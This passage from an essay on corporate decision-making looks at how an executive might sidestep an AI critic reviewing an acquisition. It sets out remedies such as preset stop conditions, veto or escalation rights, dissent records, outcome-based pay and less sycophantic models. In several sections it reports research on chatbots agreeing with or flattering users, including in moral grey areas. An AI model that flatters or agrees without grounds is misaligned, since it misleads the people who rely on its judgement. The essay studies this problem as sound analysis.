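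Finally, she can read the objections and buy the company anyway. This is the most visible way to defeat a critic, but it is also the hardest to condemn, because she may be right. Suppose she has good reasons to be 90% sure the plan is good. The critic then reports a fatal flaw, as it does for 70% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. Her confidence should fall to 72%. If a good acquisition would gain as much as a bad one would lose, she should still go ahead.

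Her desire for agreement distorts the decision by inflating the 90%. If the evidence she had before the review supported only 50%, the same report should leave her at 22%, and buying would be a mistake. Whether or not the 90% was justified, she would tell the critic that she had considered the objection and still believed in the deal. An outsider can't tell from her sincerity whether it was justified, and she may not be able to tell either.

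### Conditions fixed in advance

One remedy is for the executive to write down, before anyone knows what the critic will find, what would stop the deal. She might write that she won't buy if customers who provide a fifth of the target's revenue are free to leave within a year. The same document could fix the critic's question, the number of times it will be run and the date of the review, which should come before any public announcement. This would make it harder for her to narrow the critic's brief, consult it too late or keep asking until it agrees.

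None of the experiments described earlier tested such a rule, so the argument for it here rests mostly on the arithmetic. The rule also needs someone else to agree to any changes. Otherwise, an executive can revise her condition, as Anthropic did with its policy on pauses.

But conditions can be wrong. The customers who are free to leave might be the most loyal, and the company would then lose a good acquisition or spend weeks getting permission for an exception. A builder who knows the threshold can also arrange to meet it, for example by persuading a few customers to sign short extensions that bring the figure down to 19%. And the condition doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought of when writing it.

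### A critic who can block or escalate

A critic who can block the purchase doesn't depend on the executive's goodwill, but the company is then bound by the critic's mistakes. The critic in this example would stop 70 of every 100 bad plans and 20 of every 100 good ones. If a bad acquisition loses as much as a good one gains, this veto helps only when fewer than 78% of the proposals are good, so it would do more harm than good in a company that already screens its acquisitions well. If a bad acquisition loses three times as much, the threshold rises to 91%, so a veto makes most sense where failure would be very expensive.

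A critic who can block deals will object too often if people blame her for every bad deal she passes and never notice the good ones she stopped. JPMorgan's reviewers, by contrast, felt pressure to approve. A right to block is therefore useful only if the critic can use it without risking too much herself and has some reason not to overuse it.

Escalation is an alternative with smaller drawbacks. The critic can't stop the deal but can take an unresolved objection to the board, which must answer it before the company signs. The main drawbacks are delay and the temptation to escalate trivial points to look diligent. The board must also be willing to disagree with the executive, and formal independence may not be enough to ensure that. Park and colleagues found no significant link between a board's independence and whether the company changed its strategy.

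The researchers did find more change at companies whose chief executives sought advice from people who weren't their friends or whose backgrounds differed from their own. This suggests that the board should choose a critic from outside the executive's circle. But those chief executives had asked for the advice themselves, and may already have been more open to changing course. If so, imposing the same advisers on a reluctant executive would achieve less.

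### Recorded dissent

A record can show later whether the executive listened, though it can't force her to. It should include every run of an AI critic, the question it received, the date of each objection and her reply. Directors could then see the four unfavourable reports as well as the clean one. The Delaware earnout case showed that such records can have serious consequences in court.

People behave differently when they know a court may read what they write. Some will record every possible doubt to protect themselves, and the one objection that matters will be hard to find among thirty. Others will raise their real concerns in conversation instead of in writing. A thick file of answered objections may also look like proof that the company was careful, which would bring back the problem of permission.

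A shorter record could reduce these drawbacks. The critic might state the most serious objection and the probability that the plan will fail, and the executive might explain in a paragraph why she disagrees. If she is right to overrule the critic, the paragraph takes her ten minutes to write and will help her if the deal fails through bad luck.

### Rewards tied to outcomes

Pay that depends on how the acquisition turns out should make an executive more interested in the truth. It works best on an executive who privately doubts the deal and is pursuing it for the prestige, but it may have no effect on one who sincerely believes in it. Suppose a believer will receive $1 million if the acquisition succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. If the chance of success is 50%, she would gain nothing on average. But if she believes the chance is 90%, she expects to gain $800,000, which gives her another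 reason to go ahead.

Chief executives already risk losing their jobs if they fail. In the study by Park and colleagues, those who were flattered were more likely to be dismissed, apparently because they had kept failing strategies for too long. Their overconfidence may explain why the risk didn't deter them, since people don't take precautions against a failure they don't expect. A less simple explanation is that dismissal comes too late or too rarely to change behaviour.

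Paying executives for outcomes also penalizes them for bad luck. An executive who loses a year's bonus because of a recession may turn down good acquisitions in future. Paying the critic for accuracy avoids some of this, provided the company counts false alarms as well as missed flaws. However, the company can't learn how the deals it didn't make would have gone, and it may complete too few deals to judge the critic's accuracy.

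### Less sycophantic models

Developers can also make the AI critic less likely to agree with users just to please them, and they seem to have made some progress. The Bulgarian broadcaster БНТ Новини, in *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, describes a test by researchers in Würzburg. They wrote 192 questions in which someone describes manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justifies it and asks whether it was all right. Chatbots challenged the behaviour in nine out of ten cases. Some were more agreeable in moral grey areas, such as white lies to a partner.

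These chatbots were at least a year old, so the test doesn't show how current ones behave. But Google's newest Gemini model still missed the company's own target for a well-balanced system. The weakness in grey areas is a bad sign for business use, because few acquisitions are as clearly wrong as forging a signature.

Training a model to disagree might turn it into a critic that objects to everything. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* reports research from an October 2026 conference that suggests a way to avoid this. Four researchers found separate internal representations of flattery, sycophantic agreement and well-founded agreement in the models they studied. They could strengthen or weaken each one without much effect on the other two. A developer might therefore be able to reduce unjustified agreement without preventing the model from approving a good plan.

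A simpler method is to make the model begin its answer with "wait a minute", which Stanford University reports makes it more critical. Removing compliments is less promising, since Cheng and colleagues found that warm and neutral replies that took people's side had the same effect on their judgement.

A better model doesn't take control away from the decision-maker. An executive who can pick her own assistant may switch to one she finds easier to talk to, and a developer whose customers do this will lose money by being honest. A company can deal with part of the problem by choosing the model and its instructions itself, but it would have to accept that executives may complain, sometimes because the critic really is obtuse.

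### Whether a required procedure weakens the appetite

A required procedure might also weaken the desire for agreement, which all these remedies treat as fixed and try to work around. If every large acquisition goes to a critic, the review doesn't imply that anyone distrusts the executive, so she has less reason to take it personally. She also knows from the start that someone will ask whether discounts explain the target's growth, so she may look into it herself while she can still drop the idea without embarrassment.

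Some evidence suggests that people want agreement less than the objection assumes. The participants studied by Conlon and Schwardmann did not prefer a more sycophantic chatbot. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. The paper warns that what people choose in a conversation may differ from what they say in a survey. Still, an executive who has said publicly that she wants honest criticism may find it awkward to reject it.

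People who chose the sycophantic chatbot also liked it partly because they felt understood. A critic could make the executive feel understood without agreeing with her, by first describing the case for the acquisition so accurately that she has nothing to correct. She would then find it harder to dismiss the critic's objections as a misunderstanding.

Some decision-makers who seem to want agreement may just have received slanted evidence, like the perfectly rational users in Batista and Griffiths's model. A separate critic should help these people a good deal, because they will take the critic's evidence seriously. Likewise, if flattery helped make a chief executive overconfident, regular criticism might gradually make her less so.

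The studies don't show that these hopes, though reasonable, come true for powerful people. JPMorgan's required reviews, for instance, didn't stop its managers from pressing for a quick approval. People can get used to a procedure by coming to value it or by learning how to get through it.

A company could use its own records to find out which is happening. If the procedure is making executives less eager for agreement, the records should show them withdrawing or revising more of their proposals before the critic reports, and asking for fewer repeat reviews. If they have only learned to manage the critic, the questions they send for review will get narrower and the reports more favourable, while the acquisitions turn out no better than before.
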